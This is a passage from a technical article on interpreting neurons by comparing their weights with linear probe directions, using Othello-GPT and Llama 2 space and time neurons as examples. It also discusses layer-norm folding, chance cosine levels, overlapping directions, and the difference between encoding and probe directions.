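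A spectrum plot requires an automatic way to tell whether the feature is present. In Othello that takes a few lines of code, while for most features of ordinary text it would take a reliable classifier or many hours of labelling. Even in Othello, the plots can miss a second feature that activates the neuron in one position out of 100,000, because it would look like noise or might not occur in the sample at all. There is also no agreed amount of overlap at which a neuron stops counting as a detector for a single feature.

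### Neurons that write colours

Nanda took the layer 3 neurons whose activations varied most and compared their output weights with the colour directions. Several stood out on particular squares, with cosines of around 0.3. When such a neuron is active, it pushes the residual stream towards "mine" or "theirs" for that square.

A cosine of 0.3 is far above what you would expect from a random vector in 512 dimensions, but it means only 9% of the squared length of the output weights lies along that direction. Nanda noted that these neurons may also be doing other things. For example, a neuron that records a capture might change several squares at once, or write that a square has just flipped. The cosines with one set of directions can't distinguish these possibilities.

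Some indirect evidence suggests that neurons handle captures. The residual stream's dot product with a probe direction splits into one term for each earlier attention head and neuron, just as a logit does. Nanda calculated these terms for the colour directions in one game, one layer at a time. The MLP layers contributed almost nothing on most squares, but had a strong effect on a stripe of discs that the opponent had just captured. He guessed that MLP layers compute which discs a move captures and that attention layers gather the results from different moves.

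Later work on the attention layers fits this picture. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others that attend only to the opponent's. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) reports that most heads are of these two kinds and that their attention patterns hardly change from game to game. Maar suggests that they copy the colour of each square from earlier positions in the sequence. If so, a layer 3 neuron that writes "theirs" for one square only slightly corrects an estimate that the attention heads assemble from many moves, and a modest cosine would not be surprising.

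### The neurons that seemed to write "blank"

Before publishing his post, Nanda caught a mistake in an earlier draft. He had compared the output weights of the most variable layer 4 neurons with the blank directions, and the result looked very clean. Each neuron seemed to stand out on a single square, as though it recorded that the square was blank. He was excited at first and thought this would make a good illustration.

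Then he realised that the model did not need to do this work in layer 4. A square is blank if nobody has played on it, and every move is a token in the input, so a single attention layer can compute which squares are blank. The later paper confirmed that the first layer does this. Nanda and colleagues calculated what that layer's attention heads write for each played square, and the best-matching results had an average cosine of −0.86 with the probe direction for "empty" on that square, which means the heads write "not empty". The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from filled ones rose from 76.8% before those heads to 98.9% just after them.

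The neurons' output weights matched the unembedding vectors for the same squares better, with cosines of around 0.8 to 0.9. The neurons were raising the logits of legal moves.

Because of how Nanda trained the probe, each blank direction was a mixture of "this square is blank" and "this square is a legal move". Only a blank square can be a legal move, so any sign that a move is legal is also a sign that the square is blank. The probe was trained on the stream after layer 6, where the model has already done most of its computation of legal moves, and training used every clue that helped to predict blankness.

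Such a mixture can be misleading. Suppose a neuron's output weights point exactly along the unembedding vector for C0, and that vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the blank direction for C0. The neuron's cosine with the blank direction is then also 0.5. If its cosines with the other squares' directions are close to zero, the picture shows one bright square on an empty board, but it doesn't show that the unembedding vector fits the weights perfectly.

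Nanda also considered a more charitable interpretation, that the model aligns the two directions because this is useful. A move is legal only if its square is blank, so it would make sense for the blank direction to raise the logit a little. In that case "blank" wouldn't be entirely wrong as a description of what these neurons write. But "legal move" is the better label, because the cosines with the unembedding are much higher and the model already represents which squares are blank after its first attention layer.

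The probe's high accuracy did not reveal the problem, and the removal test that Singh and colleagues used would not have revealed it either. If blank squares differ from filled ones partly through signs of legal moves, then removing a direction that mixes blankness with legality would still leave nothing for a new probe to find. Comparing the neurons with the unembedding did reveal the problem, and it takes almost no computation. It would also help to train the blank probe on the stream just after the first attention layer, before any neuron has written information about legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the probe directions stay similar from layer to layer, so an early probe might still be usable for neurons in later layers.

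The "C0 blank" part of the reading of L5N1393 came from the same probe. Some of that cosine could come from the mixture, in which case the neuron would be responding partly to earlier signs that C0 is legal. The positions where the neuron activates strongly can't be used to tell, because C0 would be blank in them either way. The readings of D1 and E2 are more reliable because they use the colour directions.

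It is more plausible that a neuron really writes blankness in the first two layers, where the model computes which squares are blank. In Othello-GPT, the output weights of neuron L1N360 line up with the blank direction for square D2, and several layer 0 neurons seem to write that a particular square is not blank.

### A similar neuron on a smaller board

The method also works on a smaller version of the model, trained on 2 million random games on a 6×6 board. This model has 8 layers but only 256 dimensions and about 6 million parameters, and its top prediction is illegal 0.03% of the time. One of its probes is trained only to distinguish blank squares from filled ones, so there is no need to improvise a blank direction. As in the larger model, the probes can identify blank squares almost perfectly after the first attention layer.

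Neuron L5N415 in this model closely resembles L5N1393. Its input weights correspond to "F2 blank, F3 theirs, F4 mine", with the columns numbered from 1, so the three squares lie side by side in one row. This pattern makes F2 a legal move, and the neuron's output weights align with the unembedding vector for F2, so the input and output weights support the same interpretation.

The output weights also have noticeable cosines with the colour directions for two squares that the neuron doesn't read, E3 as theirs and D4 as mine. These squares lie on a diagonal from F2, and those colours would also make F2 legal. The unembedding vector for F2 overlaps with the colour directions for boards on which F2 is often legal, so any neuron that raises F2's logit also appears to write those colours. Someone who compared the output weights only with the colour directions would conclude that L5N415 updates the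 board on E3 and D4. The overlap may also distort the colour information in the residual stream, which would explain why the colour probes become less accurate in the last layers, after neurons like this one have added their output.

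## Normalisation, chance levels and overlapping directions

Nanda's recipe for reading a neuron is to compute cosines between its weights and probe directions. Anyone who applies it to another model has to determine which version of the weights to use, whether their length matters, how large a cosine could arise by chance, and how to handle overlapping probe directions. A deeper problem is that the direction that best detects a feature can differ from the direction in which the feature moves the data, as researchers who study brain recordings had worked out by 2013, so a neuron's input and output weights need to be compared with different directions.

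### Folding in layer normalisation

The formula for a neuron in the first section left out layer normalisation, which GPT-2 and Othello-GPT apply to the residual stream before each MLP layer reads it. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the stream's entries, g is the learned gain that multiplies each entry, and β is a learned offset, what goes into the neuron's nonlinearity is

w_in · (g ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β) + b

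where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The raw w_in acts on the rescaled stream, but researchers usually train probes on the stream before rescaling. A cosine between the two mixes two coordinate systems.

The remedy is to move the gain into the weights and the offset into the bias:

w′ = g ⊙ w_in

b′ = b + β · w_in

Once the mean is gone, the stream's entries add up to zero, which makes the stream perpendicular to the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Any component of w′ along that vector has no effect on the neuron. Subtracting the average entry of w′ from every entry removes it:

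w″ = w′ − mean(w′)

The neuron's input is now w″ · x/σ + b′, the same number as before, and w″ is the vector to compare with a probe direction.

Folding the normalisation into the input weights can change the cosine a lot. Suppose a stream has four dimensions, a neuron has w_in = (1, 2, 2, 0), the gain is (3, 0.5, 0.5, 1), the offset is (0.5, 0, 0.25, 0), and the probe direction lies along (1, 0, 0, −1). The raw cosine is 0.24. Folding in the gain turns the weights into (3, 1, 1, 0) and raises the cosine to 0.64. Subtracting their mean, 1.25, gives (1.75, −0.25, −0.25, −1.25) and a cosine of 0.97. Folding in the offset adds 1 to the bias. The neuron therefore detects almost nothing but this feature, although the raw cosine made it look barely related.

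Using only four dimensions exaggerates the effect of the mean. The component of a random vector along (1, 1, …, 1) makes up, on average, a quarter of the squared length in four dimensions, but only 1/512 in Othello-GPT, which has 512 dimensions. In a real model, the gain will usually matter more than the mean, unless the weights have a large average.

TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, makes these changes by default in its *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module. It also centres every weight vector that writes to the stream, because later layers subtract the mean anyway. Centring doesn't affect the model's predictions, but it changes the stream, so a researcher who trained a probe on the unprocessed model should also remove the mean from the probe direction.

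Some models use RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that has a gain but no offset and doesn't subtract the mean. For these models, TransformerLens folds in only the gain, and its documentation says to switch off the other two steps. Centring a neuron's input weights in such a model would remove a component that the neuron reads.

The division by σ can't be folded into the weights, because σ changes with the text. At a given position, σ is the same for every neuron and doesn't affect any angle, but it changes how strongly a neuron responds. *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reports that the residual stream in Othello-GPT is about 20 times as long on the first move as on any other. On that move, a feature of ordinary strength would have only about a twentieth of its usual effect on a neuron.

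### Cosines, dot products and the "an" neuron

A neuron's weight vectors can also change length without changing what the neuron does. For a ReLU, f(cz) = c f(z) for any positive c, so multiplying w_in and the bias by c multiplies the activation a by c. Dividing w_out by c then leaves the product a · w_out unchanged.

The toy neuron from the first section had w_in = (3, −4, 0) and w_out = (0, 0, 2). On the input (2, 0, 0), its activation was 6 and it added (0, 0, 12) to the stream. If we change the weights to w_in = (30, −40, 0) and w_out = (0, 0, 0.2), its activation on the same input is 60 and it still adds (0, 0, 12). But the dot product of its output weights with the third feature's direction drops from 2 to 0.2. Ranking neurons by that dot product would put these two functionally identical neurons far apart.

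With GELU the symmetry is only approximate. An input of 1 gives an activation of 0.84, while an input of 10 gives almost exactly 10, so scaling by 10 and back turns 0.84 into 1. The error is small for inputs well above zero. (Gated neurons have an exact version of the symmetry, which also allows a change of sign.)

*We Found An Neuron in GPT-2* (Miller and Neo, 2023) describes a neuron that promotes the word "an". The model predicted "an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, until "an" was always its top prediction. The dot product of the neuron's output weights with the token vector for "an", which Miller and Neo called the neuron's congruence with the token, was also high.

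A reader commenting on the post objected that one could scale the output weights down and the input weights up, so the size of the output weights meant little by itself. The reply was that the dot product is what affects the logits, though the input weights deserved attention too. Another reader pointed out that training might determine the scale. Among these rescalings, weight decay, a common penalty on the squared length of the weights, is smallest when w_in and w_out are equally long. The toy neuron's lengths are 5 and 2, so its penalty is 25 + 4 = 29, and rescaling both to √10 reduces the penalty to 20. However, the layer normalisation's gain can do part of the scaling, and the penalty may not apply to the gain.

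The correction proposed in the reply, multiplying the congruence by the average of the squared input weights, goes too far. The congruence shrinks by a factor of c while the squared input weights grow by c², so the product grows by a factor of c. Multiplying by the length of w_in instead works, and gives both versions of the toy neuron a score of 10 (5 × 2 and 50 × 0.2).

A cosine doesn't depend on c at all, so it is the right measure of what a neuron is tuned to. It is a poor measure of how much the neuron writes. For a probe direction p of length 1, that amount is

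a (w_out · p)

and it doesn't depend on c either, provided that a is the neuron's activation on real text. Suppose neuron A's output weights have length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with p, and its typical activation is 0.5. Neuron B's have length 2 and a cosine of 0.3, and its typical activation is 5. A writes 0.45 along p and B writes 3, nearly seven times as much, although A is much the purer example of a neuron that writes the feature.

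An average over all tokens can be a poor measure of a neuron's typical activation. A neuron with an activation of 5 on one token in a thousand, and 0 elsewhere, has an average activation of 0.005. Averaging only over the tokens on which the neuron is active, and reporting separately how often it is active, is more informative. Both averages require running the model on text, which reading weights was supposed to avoid.

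Token vectors, unlike probe vectors, should keep their original length in this calculation, since a longer one produces a larger change in the logit.

### How large a cosine chance produces

Two unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. If one vector is fixed and the other has length 1 and a random direction, with every direction equally likely, their cosine has the same distribution as any one of the second vector's d coordinates. Each coordinate averages 0 by symmetry, and its square averages 1/d because the d squares add up to 1. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.044 in Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions and 0.016 in a model with 4,096.

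A researcher who ranks thousands of neurons and looks at the top of the list has to allow for the search. Among N roughly independent random cosines, the largest is about

√(2 ln N / d)

| Search | d | N | Largest cosine by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, one layer of Othello-GPT | 512 | 2,048 | 0.17 |
| 64 colour directions, one layer of Othello-GPT | 512 | 131,072 | 0.21 |
| One direction, all neurons of Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 352,256 | 0.08 |
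| 100 directions, all neurons of Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 35,225,600 | 0.09 |

The formula gives a slightly high value, and the true average for the 64 colour directions is closer to 0.20. The threshold rises very slowly with the number of comparisons but falls quickly with the number of dimensions. A cosine of 0.15 would be unremarkable as the highest in a list for Othello-GPT, but in Llama-2-7B it is almost ten standard deviations from zero. The cosines of around 0.3 that Nanda found for neurons that write colours are well above the chance level for his model.

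All this assumes that the weights are isotropic, meaning that they favour no direction over any other. Trained weights do favour some directions. Gerstner and Schütze computed the cosine between the input and output weights of every neuron in 12 language models. The median cosine in each layer would be close to zero if the vectors were random, but in every model it was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

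Chance cosines are larger when weights and probe directions are concentrated in the same part of the space. If they all lay within the same 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosines would be 1/√500, or 0.045, and the largest of 352,256 random cosines would be about 0.23 instead of 0.08. A shared component has a similar effect. If every neuron's weights and the probe direction had a cosine of 0.3 with some common vector, the average cosine between neuron and probe would be about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, which is above the 0.08 maximum expected across the entire model for uniformly random directions.

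The residual stream isn't isotropic, so the angle between two weight vectors can give a wrong idea of how they behave on text. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a gated neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose two input vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.72. If the stream were spread evenly in all directions, the dot products of these two vectors with the stream would have opposite signs about a quarter of the time. On 20 million tokens of text, just one of the two opposite-sign combinations occurred 67.7% of the time.

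A better chance level comes from directions that share the real probe's general properties but have no connection to the feature. One way to get them is to shuffle the labels. The researcher keeps the saved activations, reassigns the labels to texts at random, trains a new probe, and records the largest cosine that any neuron has with it. A few hundred repetitions give a distribution of largest cosines, and a neuron stands out if its cosine with the real probe exceeds, say, 95% of them. If one text supplies many activations, they should all get the same shuffled label, because otherwise the shuffled data would contain more independent examples than the real data.

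Probes trained on shuffled labels can underestimate how much a real probe would overlap with a neuron's weights by chance. With no real feature to find, a weakly regularised probe fits accidental differences between the two groups, and it can do this most easily along directions in which the stream hardly varies. A real probe may point mostly along directions in which the stream varies a lot. If neurons' weights also favour those directions, the real probe will overlap with them more by chance than the shuffled probes do. A second comparison is therefore worthwhile, using either random directions drawn with the same covariance as a collection of real probe directions or, more simply, probes for unrelated features.

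Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a more formal version of this idea to activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active dictionary entries in one layer of Pythia-70M and tested which ones carry information about whether a film review is positive. He paired each entry with an artificial variable, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other entries but no information of its own about the label. He then trained one classifier on all 1,024 entries and knockoffs, and kept an entry only if it mattered clearly more to the classifier than its knockoff. He set the threshold so that at most 10% of the selected entries should be false discoveries on average, and 129 entries passed.

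Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other three quarters are noise or spurious correlations is too strong, since an entry can fail the test because its effect is weak or another entry carries the same information. The case for matched comparisons doesn't depend on this conclusion, because among hundreds of candidates, some will correlate with any label, and a formula for independent random vectors can't show how many.

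### Overlapping directions and the explained fraction

When probe directions overlap, a single component of a neuron's weights contributes to several cosines. For example, a neuron with weights w = (1, 0, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with p₁ = (1, 0, 0) and 0.57 with p₂ = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The part of w in the plane of p₁ and p₂ is (1, 0, 0), which accounts for half of w's squared length. The squared cosines, 0.50 and 0.32, add up to 0.82 because both count this same component.

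To count each component once, put the k directions into a matrix P as columns. The explained fraction is

wᵀP (PᵀP)⁻¹ Pᵀw / wᵀw

Here Pᵀw is the list of dot products between the directions and the weights. The matrix PᵀP contains the directions' dot products with one another, and its inverse corrects for their overlap. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, PᵀP is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the sum of squared cosines. In the example, the formula gives the correct value of 0.5.

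The intermediate result (PᵀP)⁻¹Pᵀw contains the coefficients that combine the directions into the explained part of w. In the example they are 1 and 0, so p₁ is sufficient and p₂ adds nothing. These coefficients become unreliable when two directions are almost parallel, because tiny changes in the probes can then make one coefficient much larger and the other much smaller. The explained fraction stays stable as long as the plane spanned by the two directions is stable.

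On average, k independent directions explain k/d of the squared length of a random vector in d dimensions. The chance level for Nanda's 124 directions in 512 dimensions is therefore 24%. The standard deviation is 2.7 percentage points, so the 64% he found for L5N1393 is about 15 standard deviations above chance.

However, the 64% overstates how much of the neuron is about the board. Suppose that a share B of its squared length comes from the board and the rest points in random directions. About 24% of that rest will fall into the board's space by accident, so

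B + 0.24 (1 − B) = 0.64

which gives a B of about 0.53. Slightly more than half of the neuron's input weights would then be about the board. The correction gets more important as researchers add probes. With 1,000 probes in a model with 4,096 dimensions the chance level is again 24%, and with 4,096 independent probes every neuron is 100% explained, whatever the probes are for.

It is often unclear why the directions overlap. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin trained a new copy of Othello-GPT and edited its representation of the board by adding probe directions to the residual stream. In one position, he changed the corner disc on A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. The directions for A1 and B2 overlap, so the edit also turned B2 black, and the model gave a low probability to the legal move B4.

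Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap arose because the model stores the two squares in overlapping directions or because the probe learned that B2's colour is a weak clue to A1's. The rules of the game create many such clues. For example, Nanda points out that a corner can be filled only if at least one of its three neighbours is, so a probe for an empty corner can gain accuracy by also using information about the neighbours.

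To replace a whole board at once, Baldwin used the pseudo-inverse of the probe matrix. For independent directions, this gives the matrix P(PᵀP)⁻¹, and each of its columns changes one probe's score while leaving the others as they were. For the two directions in the example above, the columns are (1, −1.33, 0) and (0, 1.67, 0). Adding the first raises the score for p₁ by 1 and doesn't affect the score for p₂. Baldwin overwrote the stream after a middle layer with a vector that gave the desired scores on all 64 squares, and the model's predictions mostly matched the new board. He tested about 28,000 such replacements, which worked best after layers 4 and 5.

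The pseudo-inverse finds the smallest change to the stream that produces the desired probe scores. The model may change the stream differently when the feature is present, and a neuron's response depends on the model's change.

### Probe directions and encoding directions

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, wrote for scientists who train linear classifiers on brain recordings and then look at the weights to see where in the brain a signal comes from. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so it gives both sensors equally large weights even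 though the second records none of the signal.

In the notation of the residual stream, let s be the strength of the feature and t the strength of the disturbance, with

x = s (1, 0) + t (1, 1)

The encoding direction of the feature is (1, 0), because the stream moves that way when s increases. The probe direction is (1, −1), because the dot product of (1, −1) with x is exactly s. The cosine between them is 0.71. Any vector v in this plane could serve as a neuron's input weights or as its output weights:

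| v | Neuron's input, if v is w_in | Change in s per unit of activation, if v is w_out | Cosine with probe direction | Cosine with encoding direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | s + t | +1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | t | −1 | −0.71 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | s + 2t | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, −1) | s | +2 | 1 | 0.71 |

A neuron with input weights (0, 1) has input t, so the feature has no effect on it, but its cosine with the probe direction is −0.71, which looks like strong inhibition by the feature. A neuron with input weights (1, 1) has an input that rises by 1 whenever s does, but its cosine with the probe direction is 0, so it looks unrelated to the feature. The encoding direction gives the right answer for both neurons, since its dot product with the input weights is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

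For output weights the roles are reversed, and the dot product with the probe direction gives the correct change in s in every row. A neuron with output weights (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with the encoding direction, but it only adds to the disturbance and does not change s. A neuron with output weights (0, 1) has a cosine of 0 with the encoding direction, but it lowers s by 1, because (0, 1) equals (1, 1) minus (1, 0).

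The same holds for any number of features. On the input side, the first section already showed that each feature contributes its strength times the dot product of w_in with its encoding direction. On the output side, let p₁ be a probe direction that recovers the strength s₁ exactly. Then

p₁ · (x + a w_out) = s₁ + a (p₁ · w_out)

Input weights are therefore best compared with encoding directions, and output weights with probe directions. This also explains why output weights are safer to interpret by comparing them with vocabulary vectors. Unembedding vectors act as probes, since the model uses them to read the final residual stream. Token embeddings are encoding directions, because the model adds them to the stream, so they suit input weights, at least in early layers.

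A cosine between input weights and a probe direction is still informative when it is close to 1. The neuron then computes nearly the same thing as the probe and detects the feature without the disturbance, as in the last row of the table. But researchers nearly always find intermediate values, which are ambiguous. A cosine of 0.4 could come from a neuron that responds to the feature or from one that responds only to something the probe subtracts.

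Most probes subtract some disturbance, such as noise, from the signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two groups differ only in the first of two measurements, but the noise in the two measurements is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second measurement twice the weight of the first. Its output correlates with the correct label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) concludes that the disturbance determines the direction of a linear model's weights more than the signal does.

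Getting from a probe direction p to an encoding direction e takes one matrix multiplication. If C is the covariance matrix of the stream, which records how its coordinates vary together, then

e ∝ C p

In the example, suppose s and t are independent with variances 1 and 4. The rows of C are then (5, 4) and (4, 4), and multiplying C by (1, −1) gives (1, 0). The probe and encoding directions coincide if C is a multiple of the identity matrix, that is, if the stream varies equally in all directions.

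The resulting encoding direction is the covariance between the stream and the probe's score. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) criticises the method because its result depends on the probe only through its predictions, so two probes with different weights but the same predictions on the data get the same encoding direction. This is a serious limitation when explaining a particular classifier, but it is harmless when reading neurons. It also suggests a shortcut, using the true labels in place of the predictions. With a yes-or-no feature, this gives the difference between the averages of the positive and negative examples. For linear discriminant analysis, a classic linear classifier, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that the conversion completely removes the influence of variables that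 only cancel noise.

So the choice between a logistic probe and a difference of averages, which the first section left open, depends on which weights the researcher wants to read. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) involves a similar choice in training. It penalises a model when its output depends on an unwanted concept, such as the applicant's gender when it screens résumés, and this requires a direction for the concept. By the algebra above, the encoding direction should suit this purpose better than the probe direction, because the penalty depends on how the output responds to a concept, which is similar to how a neuron's input responds to a feature.

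Regularisation, a penalty on large probe weights, can also bring a probe direction closer to the encoding direction. In the two-dimensional example, a ridge regression with penalty λ gives a probe along (4 + λ, −4). This direction is (1, −1) without a penalty, (2, −1) with λ = 4, and (10, −1) with λ = 36, which is almost the encoding direction. The strongly regularised probe is less accurate because it no longer cancels the disturbance. Nanda suggested high weight decay to remove irrelevant directions from his probes. It should help with input weights, but for output weights it moves the probe in the wrong direction.

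Features that occur together need one more step. If texts about politics usually mention people, the difference between political and other texts contains some of the direction for people. Haufe and colleagues handle several features at once with

E = C P S⁻¹

where the columns of P are the probe directions, S is the covariance matrix of their scores, and the columns of E are the encoding directions. This is the same as predicting the stream from all the scores together by least squares, so each column shows how the stream changes with one score while the others stay fixed. A researcher could do this for Othello-GPT by predicting its 512 coordinates from the state of every square. The result would generally differ from Baldwin's pseudo-inverse. For the single probe (1, −1), for instance, the pseudo-inverse is (0.5, −0.5), which points along the probe and not along (1, 0).

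In Othello-GPT, the gap between the two kinds of direction is probably small. Adding probe directions to the stream changes the model's moves as intended, and Singh and colleagues found nothing left for a second probe to detect after they removed the first probe's directions. The cosines for L5N1393 would therefore probably not change much. The gap could be larger in a language model, and it is easy to measure by taking the cosine between a trained probe and the difference of averages for the same labels.

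None of this would have prevented Nanda's mistake with the neurons that seemed to write "blank". Legal moves are always on blank squares, so the average stream for blank squares also reflects legality, as his probe direction did. Predicting the stream from blankness and legality together could separate the two, but a researcher would need to suspect already that legality was involved.

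## Searching language models for neurons aligned with a probe, 2023 to 2025

Researchers who read neurons in language models have no true board state to check their readings against, so they depend more on interventions, in which they change a neuron's activation and measure the effect on the model's output. Two teams have used probes to search for neurons in these models, one with probes for place and date and the other with a probe for toxic language. Later researchers retested the second search and found that most of the effect lay outside the neurons it had picked.

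### Probes for place and date

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of location and time inside Meta's Llama 2 models. They compiled six lists of 20,000 to 40,000 entries each: places in the world; places in the United States; places in New York City; historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release date; and newspaper headlines with their publication date. They ran every entry through the models and saved the residual stream at its last token.

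If the matrix A has one saved stream per row and Y contains the true coordinates or dates, ridge regression gives the probe weights

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀY

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. For centred data, AᵀY is proportional to the covariance between the stream and the label, which is the encoding direction of the previous section. The inverse matrix turns it into a probe direction.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probes on names left out of training and scored them by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a little past halfway through the layers, R² was 0.91 for places in the world, 0.89 for release dates and 0.36 for places in New York. Nonlinear probes did hardly better, and did worse on some lists, so linear directions seem to capture nearly all of the information that probes can read.

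A probe can score well even if the model has no direction for latitude. Suppose the model only stores which country a place is in, with one direction per country. Adding up those directions, each multiplied by its country's latitude, would give a good latitude probe, but the probe would have learned the geography from its labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guessing gives 0.5. The fraction rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for places in the missing countries. The probes usually placed a missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model might store regions that don't follow national borders.

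Place names can also indicate location, because the names of neighbouring places tend to occur in the same texts. Even static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, therefore contain some geographic information. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word2vec, a set of static embeddings. The paper reruns published probing analyses with static embeddings as a control.

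Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe score with a floor, the best score achievable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best achievable from the whole input. With a floor of 0.3 and a ceiling of 0.9, a probe with an R² of 0.6 is halfway between them. With a floor of 0.55 and the same ceiling, it is only a seventh of the way up. Garg applied floors computed from the text alone to four well-known claims, including that language models represent geography. Some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. This matters for interpreting neurons because a neuron aligned with a probe that relies on words like "Saint" or "Avenue" might detect only those words, not the location.

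### Space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark next compared the probe directions with the input and output weights of the models' neurons and selected neurons with high cosine similarity. They then projected the saved streams onto a selected neuron's weights and compared the results with the true coordinates or dates. For L19.3610, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the projections had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

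For input weights, this second step is a better test than the cosine, because the covariance between w_in · x and the date equals the dot product of w_in with the encoding direction. The correlation also accounts for how much w_in · x varies for other reasons, so it is low for weights that mostly pick up something else. But Llama 2's neurons are gated, so one projection doesn't determine a neuron's activation.

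These neurons also help bound how well the model represents space and time. A probe has thousands of adjustable weights and learns from the correct answers, so it may combine information that the model never combines. Its accuracy is therefore roughly an upper bound. A neuron's weights come only from training to predict the next token. If they track the date, that combination must have been useful for prediction, so a single neuron's accuracy is a lower bound. The true value is probably higher, because the model can spread a feature over many neurons. On the same list of titles and at a similar depth, the linear probe for the 7-billion-parameter model had an R² of 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, compared with 0.77 for the single neuron.

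The lower bound holds only if the neuron tracks the date itself. Titles from different decades also differ in genre, language and kind of artist, and a neuron that responds to any of these would correlate with the date. Gurnee and Tegmark report that the selected neurons were sensitive to every type of entity in their lists. This rules out a neuron that only distinguishes songs from books, but not one that detects, say, modern pop culture in general. The neurons are also the best of several hundred thousand. With 31,000 titles, sampling error can't explain a correlation of 0.77, but many directions in the stream may correlate with the date to some extent. The correlations of randomly chosen neurons would show how unusual 0.77 is.

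### Pinning a neuron and setting it to zero

To see whether the model uses L19.3610, Gurnee and Tegmark gave it prompts that named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19". They fixed the neuron's activation at the same value on every token, repeated this for a range of values, and tracked the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. Fixing the activation changed the predicted decade for all three works tested: a famous song, a film and a book.

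As with Davies's dog neuron, this tests only the output weights and doesn't show that dates are what activates L19.3610.

Ablation comes closer to testing a neuron's normal role, because setting an activation to zero removes only what the neuron would have written. Gurnee and Tegmark ablated two space neurons and two time neurons, one at a time, on Wikipedia articles about places and recent entertainment, and listed the ten contexts in which the loss on the next token rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a rise of 1 means this probability fell by a factor of about 2.7.

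| Neuron | Largest rise in loss | The ten most affected contexts |
|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | 2.11 | All about climate; in seven, the next token is the code for a tropical climate type |
| L20.7423 (space) | 1.97 | All about Europe; in five, the next token is "Europe" |
| L18.9387 (time) | 2.25 | Nine about pop music, mostly from the early 1990s, where a title comes next |
| L19.3610 (time) | 1.08 | Seven titles, one name and two dates |

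The table suggests narrower labels than "space" and "time". L20.7423 could be detecting Europe, which would still make it correlate with latitude and longitude on a worldwide list of places. This is the same problem as with country features, but in a single neuron. L20.7573 might detect the tropics. Only two of the ten contexts for L19.3610, the neuron with the striking effect on decades, involve predicting part of a date. However, a model could use an album's date to recall its title, so the other contexts don't rule out a time neuron.

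The bigger limitation is that Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten contexts most affected by removing L19.3610. Such a list can be made for any neuron, just as 30 top tokens can be listed for any vector. Comparing the average change in loss on dates and on other tokens with the same figures for random neurons would show whether L19.3610 matters for dates in general.

Gurnee and colleagues made a similar comparison earlier in 2023, for neurons they found by probing activations. In a model with 70 million parameters, setting one French neuron to zero raised the average loss on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. Doing the same to a French neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised the loss on French text by 0.2%. The larger model has over 40 times as many neurons, so it may spread the same function across more of them, or other neurons may compensate when one is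 removed. A neuron's label could therefore be right even if ablating the neuron has little effect.

Researchers can also ablate the probe direction, as Singh and colleagues did successfully in Othello-GPT. In other models, however, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that ablating a single probe direction doesn't remove the information the probe detected, so the change in performance can't show whether the model's performance depends on that information. The paper recommends training a new probe on the ablated activations before interpreting the result. The same check would work for neurons. If a new date probe in a later layer does just as well after L19.3610 is set to zero, other parts of the model supply the same information.

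### Output weights close to a toxicity probe

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, searched for neurons aligned with a probe to explain what safety training changes inside a model. They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. They trained the probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic online comments, using the last layer's residual stream averaged over each comment's tokens. It correctly classified 94% of comments not used in training.

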